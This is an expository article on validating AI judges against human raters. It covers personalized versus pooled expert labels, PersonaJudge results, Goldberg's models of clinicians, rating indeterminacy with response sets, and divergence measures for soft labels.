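These results support only the claim that an expert's own scores usually predict that expert's next score better than colleagues' scores do. They justify having judges predict individual experts only if one has already decided that an expert's own verdict is the right answer, as Hirota and colleagues did when they compared every judge with each expert's labels.

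The aggregate judge was also a weak stand-in for pooling because none of its examples had a pooled label. Each had one expert's score, never from the expert the judge had to predict, so a strict expert's 2 might appear next to a generous expert's 4 for ideas of similar quality. A judge meant to predict the panel's median would get nine examples labeled with medians. Nobody tested the aggregate judge on predicting the median, so its results don't measure how well a judge can predict a pooled label.

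Other studies suggest that pooled labels can be quite predictable even when experts barely agree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts' scores had an average correlation of only 0.158 with each other, but an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' mean. This is less odd than it looks. By the formula for averages of raters, the means of two panels of 16 such experts would correlate at about 0.75, so the panel had a fairly stable opinion that was hard to see in any one member. (Most scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little to rank and makes all these correlations less certain.)

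*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with 36 people. The judge tracked the group's average rating better than 29 of them did, with each person's own ratings left out of the average. It did about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen people's ratings. One possible explanation in the paper is that training teaches modern models to reflect the preferences of people in general. A judge like this could predict a pooled label very well and still predict any particular rater's verdicts poorly.

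Pooling can still misrepresent everyone, as it did when two experts' opposite weightings produced a winner neither would have chosen. But Hirota and colleagues have only weak evidence that this happened in their data. They infer it from the aggregate judge's lower scores and from the medical-records case, where they suspect the score of 4 reflects a standard nobody holds. To test this, they would have to compare the pooled scores with each expert's to see whether any expert would have agreed.

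### Whether the experts were consistent

The evidence that experts are consistent with themselves is also indirect, because no expert scored the same ideas twice. Hirota and colleagues infer consistency from the personalized judge's advantage, which is reasonable up to a point, since examples from an erratic expert would be of little use. But the advantage shows only that some of an expert's scoring is predictable. Without repeated scores, nobody can tell how much of the rest is occasion noise.

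They also point out that experts agreed more when selecting good ideas than when giving exact scores, and conclude that the disagreement is structured, not random. But they measured agreement on scores with alpha and agreement on selection with Jaccard similarity, which have different chance levels. Alpha is zero when the scores are unrelated to the ideas. If two experts each pick 50 of 100 ideas at random, they will have about 25 in common out of 75 picked by either, a Jaccard similarity of one third. Such a pair could have an alpha of 0 and a similarity of 0.33 while agreeing no better than chance on either measure.

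The chance level also depends on how many ideas each expert puts above the median. This can be fewer than half, because many ideas can tie at the median on a four-point scale. If two experts each put 20 of 100 ideas above it at random, about 4 ideas would be on both lists and 36 on at least one, for a similarity of 0.11. Each pair's similarity therefore has to be compared with that pair's own chance level to tell whether the two experts share a view of which ideas are good.

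More evidence comes from the judges' explanations. Hirota and colleagues measured how similar the explanations were when judges modelled two different experts, and compared this with how much the experts themselves agreed. The correlation was 0.31 for personalized judges and almost zero for the others.

They read this as a sign that the judges had picked up how each expert reasons. A simpler possibility is that the explanations match because the scores do, even if neither explanation resembles what the expert was thinking. Two experts who agree will have given similar scores, so their personalized judges will tend to give an idea the same score too, and a model asked to justify a 2 will write something different from a model asked to justify a 4. Comparing explanations only where the judges gave the same score would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

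### Descriptions of people or their past choices

Some researchers have tried to predict individuals' verdicts from descriptions of them instead of from their past scores. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave models a "persona", with details such as a person's age, job and stated interests, and asked which of two answers that person would prefer. GPT-4, the best model tested, was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

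Even that average is inflated by a set of Reddit posts on which GPT-4 scored 94.6%, largely because one answer openly matched the description and the other didn't. GPT-4 scored 63.5% on opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to sad news stories.

The errors probably came more from the descriptions than from the model. On 300 survey questions, people who read the same descriptions were about as accurate as GPT-4 (63.3% against 62.3%). As Dong and colleagues point out, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't tell you much about what they like to drink. They also asked GPT-4 how certain it was of its answers. Its accuracy on the surveys rose to 80.4% when counting only answers with a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, but those covered only 480 of about 3,000 questions.

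Hirota and colleagues borrowed this filter and dropped predictions with a certainty below 80. The models were almost always confident, so the filter removed less than 0.32% of predictions for any criterion and field. They also cite Dong and colleagues as evidence that a rater's scoring history helps, although that study tested descriptions of raters, not their scoring histories.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2021 study that supports using people's own labels. In that study, a small number of a person's annotations, chosen from highly controversial texts, gave significantly better predictions than a general model. Choosing controversial texts makes sense because a text that everyone labels the same way can't show how one person differs from the rest.

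### PersonaJudge

A larger test, *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, July 2026), collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. Annotators read conversations with two possible replies and chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in another. They could also choose "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who each judged 100 conversations, and three people judged every conversation.

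Four models then predicted the choices on 60 of each person's conversations, using one to eight examples from the other 40. All four, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were more than a year old by then, so current models may do better.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Model with no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Model with the rater's own examples | 48.0% | 51.0% |
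| Always guessing the rater's commonest label | 49.9% | 46.8% |

He and colleagues ran a control to test whether it mattered whose examples the model saw. On the conversations where they could make the comparison, accuracy on harmlessness was 0.477 with the rater's own examples and 0.450 with another rater's. On helpfulness it was 0.515 and 0.471, and both differences are statistically significant. With eight examples, the gap was about four percentage points on each task. The models therefore learned only a little about individual raters.

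Always guessing the label that a rater uses most often did slightly better than the models on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The experiment's design may have limited the models. When predicting whether a rater would choose neutral, a model usually got equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples, so the examples did not show which raters chose neutral most of the time and which hardly ever did. A developer could tell the judge what percentage of the time each rater chooses neutral.

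The effect of personal examples varied widely between raters. Across the four models, adding personal examples lowered accuracy on harmlessness for 11 of the 21 raters, though often only slightly. The entire average gain came from two unusual raters whose verdicts the models had predicted badly without examples. For one of them, accuracy rose from 12% to 53%.

The best results came from examples that included the rater's reasons. After judging, raters watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. With eight such examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points better than with no examples. However, He and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings, and after correcting for this, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant. The explanations were also slow to collect, taking about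 five minutes per item, while the original choices took less than one. Records of clicks and scrolling took no extra effort to collect, but they made the predictions worse.

### Cases where the rater disagrees with the majority

Personalized judges are most useful when a rater disagrees with the group, because a judge that predicts the consensus will get those cases wrong. In the PersonaJudge data, raters disagreed with the majority of the three annotators in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, the models predicted the rater's label with an accuracy of 0.367 on harmlessness and 0.360 on helpfulness.

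He and colleagues argue that any success in these cases must come from information about the individual, since predicting the consensus would score zero. But random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, so the models beat chance by about three percentage points.

Another of their figures looks better. When the models departed from the consensus in these cases, they chose the rater's label 61.7% and 63.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice between the two remaining labels. The models may have done this too without knowing anything about the rater. Suppose two annotators choose neutral and the third prefers reply A, which is slightly better. A model that can tell which reply is better will side with the third annotator without having seen any of that person's choices. A fair test would compare these figures with those of a model that saw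 no examples of the rater's choices.

The consensus is less reliable than it appears. Always predicting the majority label would match individual raters 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness, but the majority includes the rater's own vote. Even if three people chose among the labels at random, each would match the majority 71% of the time whenever there was one. In some cases where a rater departs from the consensus, the other two may therefore have happened to make the same mistake.

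Raters who often disagreed with the others were the hardest to predict. On helpfulness, the correlation between a rater's rate of disagreement and the models' accuracy was −0.68. This is a problem for personalized judges, which have the most to offer these raters. Perhaps these raters have unusual standards that four or eight examples can't convey, or perhaps they are just erratic. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same conversations again, a gap they acknowledge.

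### Models that outperform the expert they copy

All these experiments test how well a judge predicts what raters do, including their slips and the effects of passing moods. A judge that has learned a rater's individual standard, the rule the rater would apply when careful, therefore loses points whenever the rater slips.

Psychologists noticed long ago that a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge, because judges don't always follow the standard they are trying to apply. Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from their results on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scales to that clinician's ratings. He did this without using the patients' actual diagnoses, so the formula captured only how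 the clinician usually combined the scales.

Goldberg then compared both the clinicians and their formulas with the diagnoses. An equation from earlier research shows why either one could win:

clinician's accuracy = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

formula's accuracy = G·R_e

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between that sum's predictions and those of the clinician's formula, so it measures how good the clinician's weights are. R_s measures how closely the clinician's judgments match the formula. C captures any skill that a weighted sum misses, such as spotting an informative combination of scales.

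For the typical clinician, R_e was 0.46, G was 0.68, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. The formula scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. By departing from their own weights, clinicians lost about 0.07 and gained 0.05 back through skill that the formula lacked. Overall they did slightly worse than their own formulas. These are the actual correlations with the diagnoses:

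| Who or what made the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The gain is small, and in two of the seven patient groups the typical clinician beat the formula. But *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later found a similar pattern across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, ranging from laboratory exercises to professional forecasts. People's average accuracy was 0.55, while the estimated accuracy of formulas fitted to their own judgments was 0.64. Replacing people with such formulas became known as judgmental bootstrapping.

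These averages may be biased. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not correct for measurement error and other features of study design.

Goldberg's result supports predicting an expert's standard over predicting the expert's behaviour, but not modelling experts separately when the aim is to get the diagnosis right. The average of all 29 clinicians was more accurate than the typical clinician's formula (0.35 against 0.31). A formula removes a clinician's slips but keeps every mistaken belief about which scales matter. Averaging also lets different clinicians' mistakes cancel out. When diagnoses were available, a formula fitted to them was more accurate than either.

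If a business idea has no recorded outcome, no one can show that the expert's formula is more accurate than the expert, only that it applies the expert's weights more consistently. That consistency is still useful if the aim is to stand in for that expert.

### Whether a judge should copy slips

A judge usually can't copy an expert's random slips, even if its developer wants it to. Suppose an expert gives the score their standard implies 80% of the time and otherwise slips by a point, equally often up or down. A judge that always gives the score the standard implies will match the expert 80% of the time. A judge that slips just as often as the expert will usually slip on different ideas, and will match only 66% of the time (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 for when both slip the same way).

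So even a developer who cares only about matching behaviour should usually aim for the standard, though it is hard to learn from few examples. Goldberg had hundreds of ratings from each clinician, so a few careless ones made little difference to the weights. In a prompt with nine examples, one careless score is a ninth of the evidence, and the judge may treat it as a rule. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the expert to check the examples first.

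Some lapses are predictable, though. An expert may become harsher late in the day or score an idea lower after an unusually good one. If the judge's input includes the time of day or the order of the ideas, it can learn these patterns and match the expert's scores more often. But it would then be worse at applying the standard, since the expert presumably doesn't think an idea's value depends on when it is scored.

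Other habits, such as often choosing neutral, are harder to classify. Among the ten PersonaJudge raters who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). These raters may have a high standard for calling one reply better, or they may be avoiding difficult choices. The labels look the same in either case, so a judge trained on them will learn the habit but not the reason for it.

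A judge can also exaggerate a rater's tendencies. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to write explanations typical of one annotator and unlike those of the others. This made the annotator easier to identify from the explanations, but the paper warns against exaggerating an annotator's recognizable features. A judge trained this way might treat an expert's mild preference for feasibility as a strong one.

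### Whether a judge should copy prejudices

Prejudice is the most serious case, because it can be perfectly consistent. Suppose an expert always scores ideas a point lower when they are described in clumsy English. This habit will pass any test of consistency as part of a stable standard, and a personalized judge that copies it will agree with the expert more often than one that doesn't.

Goldberg's formulas could use only the 11 scales he gave them. They could reproduce a prejudice linked to one of those scales, but they could not take a patient's accent into account. A language model reads the whole description and can pick up any pattern in it, including ones that neither the expert nor the developer has noticed. It will also apply the pattern to thousands of ideas, whereas the expert would have scored a few dozen and might have reconsidered.

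Whether a judge should copy a rater's prejudice depends on what the judge is for. He and colleagues suggest using individual models to audit evaluations, for example to check whose views are left out. An auditor who wants to know how a particular panel treats foreign applicants needs a judge that reproduces the panel's prejudices, because a judge without them would hide the problem. An entrepreneur preparing to pitch to a particular investor likewise wants to know how that investor will react. But if the judge's scores decide which ideas get money, copying the prejudice repeats the harm, and high agreement with the expert doesn't justify it.

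Developers can look for such habits by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. They can give an expert similar ideas, some in polished English and some in clumsy English, and see whether the scores differ on average. If they do, the developers can show the expert the pattern and ask whether it was intended. An expert who is embarrassed by the habit has disowned it, so the judge should predict the scores the expert would have given without it.

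The same approach works for single scores. When the judge and the expert disagree about an idea, the developer can show the expert both scores a few weeks later without saying which is which. If the expert now prefers the judge's score, the expert's original score was probably a slip. If the expert defends the original, the judge's model of the expert's standard is missing something. Labelling the scores would bias the test, because some people defer to a computer and others are inclined to disagree with it.

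An expert may also defend the prejudice by saying that people who write badly run bad companies. The prejudice is then part of the expert's standard, and a judge that leaves it out no longer predicts that expert's verdicts. The developer has to decide whether to count this expert's standard at all, or at least whether to count it on this point. Records of how funded companies performed, if they exist, may show that the expert is wrong about clumsy writers. Without such records, the developer still has to justify the standard's use to the people whose ideas score lower under it.

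## When an item has more than one acceptable rating

An expert who scores an idea 2 may have thought that either a 2 or a 3 was acceptable, and picked the 2 because the form allowed only one answer. On the innovativeness rubric, for example, an idea can be both a "known use case" (a 2) and "a use case I hadn't thought of" (a 3) if hospitals already use something similar but the expert had never heard of it.

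Whether an item has more than one acceptable rating matters most when the votes split. Suppose ten raters have to say whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, and five say yes and five say no. Five may be sure that it is toxic and the other five sure that it isn't. Or the reply may be a rude joke that could be fine among friends, and all ten raters think either answer is reasonable and just picked one. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but a judge that answers "toxic" contradicts five raters in the first case and none in the second.

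The usual consistency tests can give misleading results for the second panel. If the raters answer again a week later, many will give a different rating, which will look like occasion noise even though nobody was careless or changed their mind. If one rater always says "toxic" when in doubt, that habit will look like severity.

### Forced choices and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. An item is indeterminate if its rating criteria have several valid interpretations, so that a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Unlike faultless disagreement, this can happen with a single rater.

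Guerdan's code repository for the paper lists three causes of indeterminacy: missing context, an imprecise definition of the property, and fundamental disagreement among raters. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a related workshop paper, gives "stereotype" as an example of a poorly defined concept. Developers can add context and tighten definitions, but some indeterminacy usually remains for properties such as helpfulness.

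Most rating forms use a forced-choice question, which asks for exactly one option. The alternative is a response-set question, which asks the rater to select every reasonable option. With the options "toxic" and "not toxic", there are three possible response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. A forced-choice question doesn't let raters answer "both". On a scale from 1 to 5, there are 31 possible response sets, or 15 if raters may select only neighbouring scores.

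Developers can also add a "maybe" option, as long as they tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Without that instruction, some unsure raters will still choose "toxic" and others will choose "maybe".

Guerdan and colleagues model how a rater gets from an opinion to a recorded answer. Each rater has a stable response set, the options that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. This is close to what an individual standard implies for one item, except that it may contain several ratings. The rater may then make a mistake and report a different set. Finally, a forced-choice question makes the rater pick one option from the set. In symbols,

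O = F(Eθ*)

where θ* is the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of each kind of error, F contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set, and O is the resulting share of votes for each option.

Suppose 100 raters assess one reply. Eighty would accept only one answer, and eight of them select the wrong one by mistake. The other 20 would accept both answers, but ten of them overlook the innocent reading and report only "toxic". Of the ten who still report both, three choose "toxic" when they have to pick one.

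| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Reported response sets | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| Forced choices | 69 | 31 | not allowed |

The vote is 69 to 31, but on careful reflection 80 of the raters would accept "toxic" and 40 would accept "not toxic", including 20 who would accept both. Guerdan and colleagues want judges to match the 80 and 40, which reflect real differences in interpretation without the vote's errors or forced choices.

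The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates and resolve doubt in the same way, which is a strong assumption for expert panels. If one doctor always diagnoses disease when in doubt and another never does, they may have the same response sets and still disagree on every borderline image. The model would treat this difference in their habits as random variation.

### Why more votes don't help

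The share of votes for "toxic", leaving errors aside, is

t + f·b

where t is the share of raters who accept only "toxic", b is the share who accept both answers, and f is the probability that someone who accepts both will choose "toxic". Very different panels can produce the same total.

| Panel | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | f | Votes for "toxic" | Would accept "toxic" |
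|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly divided | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| All in doubt | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Mixed | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Hiring a thousand more raters would give a more precise estimate of the 50% but no information about b. Even knowing f isn't enough to determine b, because if f is 50%, every value of b fits the votes as long as the remaining raters split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that when a form has fewer options than there are response sets, infinitely many distributions of response sets are consistent with the same votes.

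The difference can change whether a filter should block a reply. Suppose a company wants to block any reply that at least 70% of raters would accept calling toxic. It should block the reply for the last two panels and allow it for the first. The 70% cut-off is a policy choice, and a company more worried about censorship might set it higher.

Response sets also affect whether an average is a good prediction. Suppose one expert gives the medical-records idea a 2 and another gives it a 4, so the mean is 3. If the first would also accept a 3, and so would the second, then 3 may be the one score they both accept, and a judge that predicts it misrepresents neither. If the first would accept only a 1 or a 2 and the second only a 4 or a 5, then 3 is wrong for both. We can't tell which case applies from the original scores, but we could find out by asking each expert which other scores they would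 accept.

That question needs careful wording, because "reasonable" can mean two things. An expert may select 4 because their own standard allows it, or because colleagues whose judgment they respect would give a 4. In the second case, the response set partly reflects what the expert expects others to think, and a judge trained on it no longer predicts that expert's standard. Asking "Which of these scores would you be willing to give?" would avoid some of this confusion.

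### How forced choices can select the wrong judge

Suppose a company tests two AI judges on 100 replies. All the human raters think 60 are clearly harmless. They think the other 40 could reasonably be rated either toxic or not toxic, but when forced to choose, they say "not toxic".

Judge A has the same response sets as the raters, but outputs "toxic" when forced to choose in a doubtful case. Judge B rates all 100 replies as clearly harmless. On forced choices, judge A agrees with the raters on 60 replies and judge B on all 100, so the standard check selects B.

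If the company wants to block anything that raters could reasonably call toxic, B will miss all 40 of those replies. Judge A's only fault was that it resolved doubt differently from the raters, so if it answered with response sets, it would block all 40. Under the opposite policy of blocking only replies that nobody could reasonably defend, it would allow them, because its response sets show that they are defensible.

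Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by response-set validation. (An early preprint reported 34%, but that was for five models on one toxicity task.) In an example in the code repository, o3-mini was the best judge but came only fourth when the judges were ranked by forced choices.

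A later preprint, from August 2025, describes the method in detail, with eight models instead of nine. The tasks covered properties such as the toxicity of comments, the fluency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. Guerdan and colleagues sampled each model's answers ten times per item to estimate how often it gave each forced choice and each response set. They then took the judge that each agreement measure ranked highest and checked how well it matched the raters' decisions about which outputs to block, and how well it estimated the share of outputs that had a given property.

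The models resolved doubt in different ways. The researchers described this with β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, estimates of β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure for this task, but choosing it as the judge added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

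But the human datasets contained only forced choices, so nobody knew the raters' actual response sets. The researchers constructed them by assuming a value of β for each task and trying a range of values based on the models' own answers. If a share v of raters votes "toxic", the share who would accept "toxic" is

v + β(1 − v)

With v at 50% and β at 0.8, this gives the 90% figure above for the mixed panel. The experiments therefore show how badly standard validation can go wrong if people are in doubt about as often as the models were, but they don't measure how often people are in doubt.

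This affects how much weight to give the headline figure. In the preprint, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the response-set measure until β for humans reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A developer would gain little from changing the form on a task where raters are seldom in doubt. The researchers also scored both jobs against the constructed response sets, which favors a measure based on response sets. That is fair if the aim is to respect everything raters find acceptable, but not if a company has deliberately asked them for their single best answer.

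Developers with existing forced-choice data don't have to start again. In the preprint's simulations, about 100 ratings with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to estimate β and select judges almost as well as with complete information. However, the researchers used the same β for every item in a task, which is a weakness because a rater who says "not toxic" about a weather report is probably sure, while one who says it about a rude joke may not be. A developer should include plenty of borderline items among the 100 and check whether β differs for them.

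According to the repository, selecting every reasonable answer may be easier for raters than choosing one when the options are only yes and no, but harder when there are many options. It also reports that hastily collected response sets are still useful for ranking judges, since the raters' mistakes affect every judge's comparison, but are less reliable for measuring how good any one judge is. The framework doesn't cover continuous scales, such as a factuality score from 1 to 100.

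### Predicting how the votes will split

Most existing datasets contain several raters' forced choices for each item, but no response sets. Developers can still combine these choices into a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each option. If seven of ten raters call a reply toxic, the usual hard label is "toxic", while the soft label is 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic".

Log loss is one way to score a judge that predicts these shares. But its lowest possible value is above zero whenever raters disagree, which makes scores hard to compare between items. Subtracting that lowest value leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

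KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

where p is the raters' distribution and q is the judge's. It is zero for a perfect prediction, and infinite if the judge gives no probability to an answer that some rater chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½KL(p, m) + ½KL(q, m)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. When raters split evenly between two options, the scores look like this:

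| Judge's probability for "toxic" | KL divergence | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.31 |

Like log loss, both measures ignore the distance between scores. On ordered scales, the Wasserstein distance is often more sensible because it measures how far the judge's probability would have to move to match the raters'. If every rater gives an idea a 2, the distance is one point for a judge certain of a 3 and three points for a judge certain of a 5.

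The choice of measure also matters when developers have only forced choices for selecting a judge. In their preprint, Guerdan and colleagues recommend KL divergence in the direction shown above and warn against the reverse, KL(q, p), but in their repository they recommend JSD. Both measures are workarounds, because a soft label made from forced choices is still 50–50 for both the firmly divided panel and the panel where everyone is in doubt.

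A handful of raters also gives only a rough picture of the wider population. Suppose the population splits evenly on a reply, and a judge correctly predicts 50%. A panel of three can't split evenly. It will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2 to 1 the rest of the time, so the judge's average JSD will be about 0.09 even though its prediction is perfect.

### Whether language models can do it

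Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labeled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". All the annotators agreed on a quarter of the comments, and no two of them shared a label on another quarter. Four LLMs each labeled every comment 40 times, at four randomness settings, and the researchers treated the 40 answers as the model's distribution. They also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model trained on labels from the same collection.

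Entropy measures how spread out the labels for each comment are. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes split evenly between two emotions. The correlations below show whether a model's answers were more spread out on the comments that people disagreed about.

| Model | Average JSD from humans | Correlation between human and model entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on this task | 0.299 | 0.471 |
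| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The LLMs' distributions were far from the human ones, and their uncertainty was a poor predictor of where people would disagree. Making their answers more random helped only a little. For GPT-5.4-mini, average JSD fell from 0.575 at the lowest randomness setting to 0.554 at the highest.

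Part of this gap arises because the LLMs often chose a different emotion from the annotators, even when there was no disagreement to predict. On comments where all the annotators agreed, the LLMs still had an average JSD of 0.31 to 0.56, against 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four chose disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely. The entropy correlations, which are also weak, are therefore better evidence about disagreement than the JSD figures.

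The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. For gratitude, the share of a model's answers correlated with the share of human votes at 0.59 to 0.76. For approval, which readers often have to infer from context, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.15. A judge of expert work may have a similar problem if a verdict depends on background knowledge that isn't in the text.

Inoshita and colleagues also tried to correct the models' distributions. Their most successful method learned, for each emotion, how to convert the model's share of answers into the human share. It lowered JSD by 12% to 14% for three of the models but raised it for Qwen, which had started closest to the human votes. Even after correction, the models were much further from the human votes than RoBERTa was. Labels from the task seem to have helped more than a larger model did, but all four LLMs were small or low-cost,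 and stronger ones may do better.

The study leaves open whether an LLM could predict the split if asked directly what share of readers would choose each emotion. The researchers instead asked each model for its own label many times, and they acknowledge that random variation in its answers is not the same as disagreement between people. A model able to predict that half of all readers will find a comment funny could still answer "amusement" 40 times out of 40, because repeated labeling tests a different ability.

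Other work supports this. Inoshita and colleagues cite research by Ni and colleagues, who found across several tasks that LLMs generally struggle to model human disagreement. The best systems in the 2025 LeWiDi competition built their distributions from predictions for each rater and needed the raters' identities to do so.

### Two panels with the same distributions

Even a perfect prediction of the distribution of ratings doesn't identify which raters disagree. Suppose two panels, each with raters numbered 1 to 10, label five replies. On every reply, eight raters in each panel say "acceptable" and two say "unacceptable".

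| | Raters who say "unacceptable" in panel A | Raters who say "unacceptable" in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 9 and 10 | 1 and 2 |
| Reply 2 | 9 and 10 | 3 and 4 |
| Reply 3 | 9 and 10 | 5 and 6 |
| Reply 4 | 9 and 10 | 7 and 8 |
| Reply 5 | 9 and 10 | 9 and 10 |

A judge that always predicts 80% "acceptable" is exactly right about both panels. Krippendorff's alpha is also the same for both, because it depends only on how many raters give each answer to each reply. In either panel, two randomly chosen raters agree 64% of the time.

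But panel A has a stable minority. Raters 9 and 10 always agree with each other and never with anyone else, whereas in panel B everyone is in the minority exactly once. If the two dissenters on each reply were picked at random, the chance of getting the same pair all five times would be about one in four million. Anyone who knows who gave each rating can therefore see that panel A's pattern isn't luck, but the soft labels alone don't show the pattern.

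As with the steady and erratic raters earlier, a personalized judge could soon predict every answer in panel A. But if the dissent in panel B comes only from occasional slips, no judge can expect to be right more than 80% of the time.

It also affects who is overruled when a company follows the majority. The same two raters are overruled on every reply in panel A, while each rater in panel B is overruled once in five replies.

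The distribution can also be wrong when the mix of users differs from the mix of raters. Suppose raters 9 and 10 are nurses, the other eight are software engineers, and each rater is typical of their profession. If the users are half nurses and half engineers, the best estimate of their split is 50–50, not 80–20. A developer who kept the raters' identities can calculate this from the existing ratings, but one who kept only the soft labels has to collect new ratings.

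Knowing who gave each rating doesn't explain why the raters disagree, however. Raters 9 and 10 may firmly believe that all five replies are unacceptable. Or all ten raters may think both ratings are reasonable, and these two may habitually choose "unacceptable" when in doubt. A personalized judge would predict their votes equally well in either case. To find out which it is, the developer has to ask raters 9 and 10 whether they would also accept the other rating.

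## What agreement with humans shows about a judge

Developers usually justify trusting an AI judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. What this agreement proves depends on which human scores they compared the judge with and how they plan to use the judge's scores.

### From a score to a decision

Educational testing researchers have long faced a similar problem. The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes validation as an argument that leads step by step from a score to its use. Validity belongs to the claims people make about what scores mean and how to use them, rather than to the test itself, and each claim needs its own evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* takes a similar view of text labels, whose true values usually can't be observed, and treats agreement with human coders as one source of evidence among several.

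For a judge that gives a business idea a 4, the argument might go like this:

1. The judge would give the idea about the same score again.
2. The score is close to what suitable experts would give.
3. Ideas that these experts score highly tend to succeed.
4. So the fund should back ideas that the judge scores 4 or higher.

Agreement with humans supports step 2 but not step 3, which needs records of what happened to earlier ideas. Step 4 also depends on how the loss from a bad investment compares with the loss from missing a good one. Step 2 is itself vague, because "suitable experts" could mean the average of a panel or the one expert who will use the scores. A correlation of 0.50 can be the best possible result for one of these targets and a poor result for the other.

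### How high agreement can go

To see why, suppose a panel's scores have a total variance of 1, with 0.25 from the shared value, 0.55 from stable individual differences and 0.20 from occasion noise. Severity is left out because it doesn't affect correlations. Any two experts' scores have only the shared value in common, so they correlate at 0.25.

If a judge predicts the shared value perfectly, its scores have a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.50, and their covariance with one expert's scores is 0.25. The expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.50 × 1) = 0.50. No judge that uses only the shared value can achieve a higher correlation.

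The same judge looks better against a panel's mean, because averaging shrinks everything the experts don't share. The mean of n experts has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75/n, so the correlation becomes

0.50 / √(0.25 + 0.75/n)

which is 0.71 for three experts and 0.92 for sixteen. The judge hasn't changed.

A second judge perfectly predicts expert A's individual standard, which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80. Its scores correlate with A's actual scores at √0.80, or 0.89, and A's occasion noise keeps the correlation below 1. Its correlation with any other expert's scores is only 0.25/√0.80, or 0.28.

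The last column of the table shows how an ordinary human expert, who is neither A nor on the panel, would do in the same comparisons.

| Compared with | Perfect judge of the shared value | Perfect judge of expert A | Another human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Expert B | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Mean of three experts other than A | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Mean of sixteen experts other than A | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

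A correlation of 0.50 with expert A is perfect if the judge is meant to predict the shared value, but mediocre if it is meant to predict A's own verdicts. A correlation of 0.50 with the mean of sixteen experts is barely better than another human would get.

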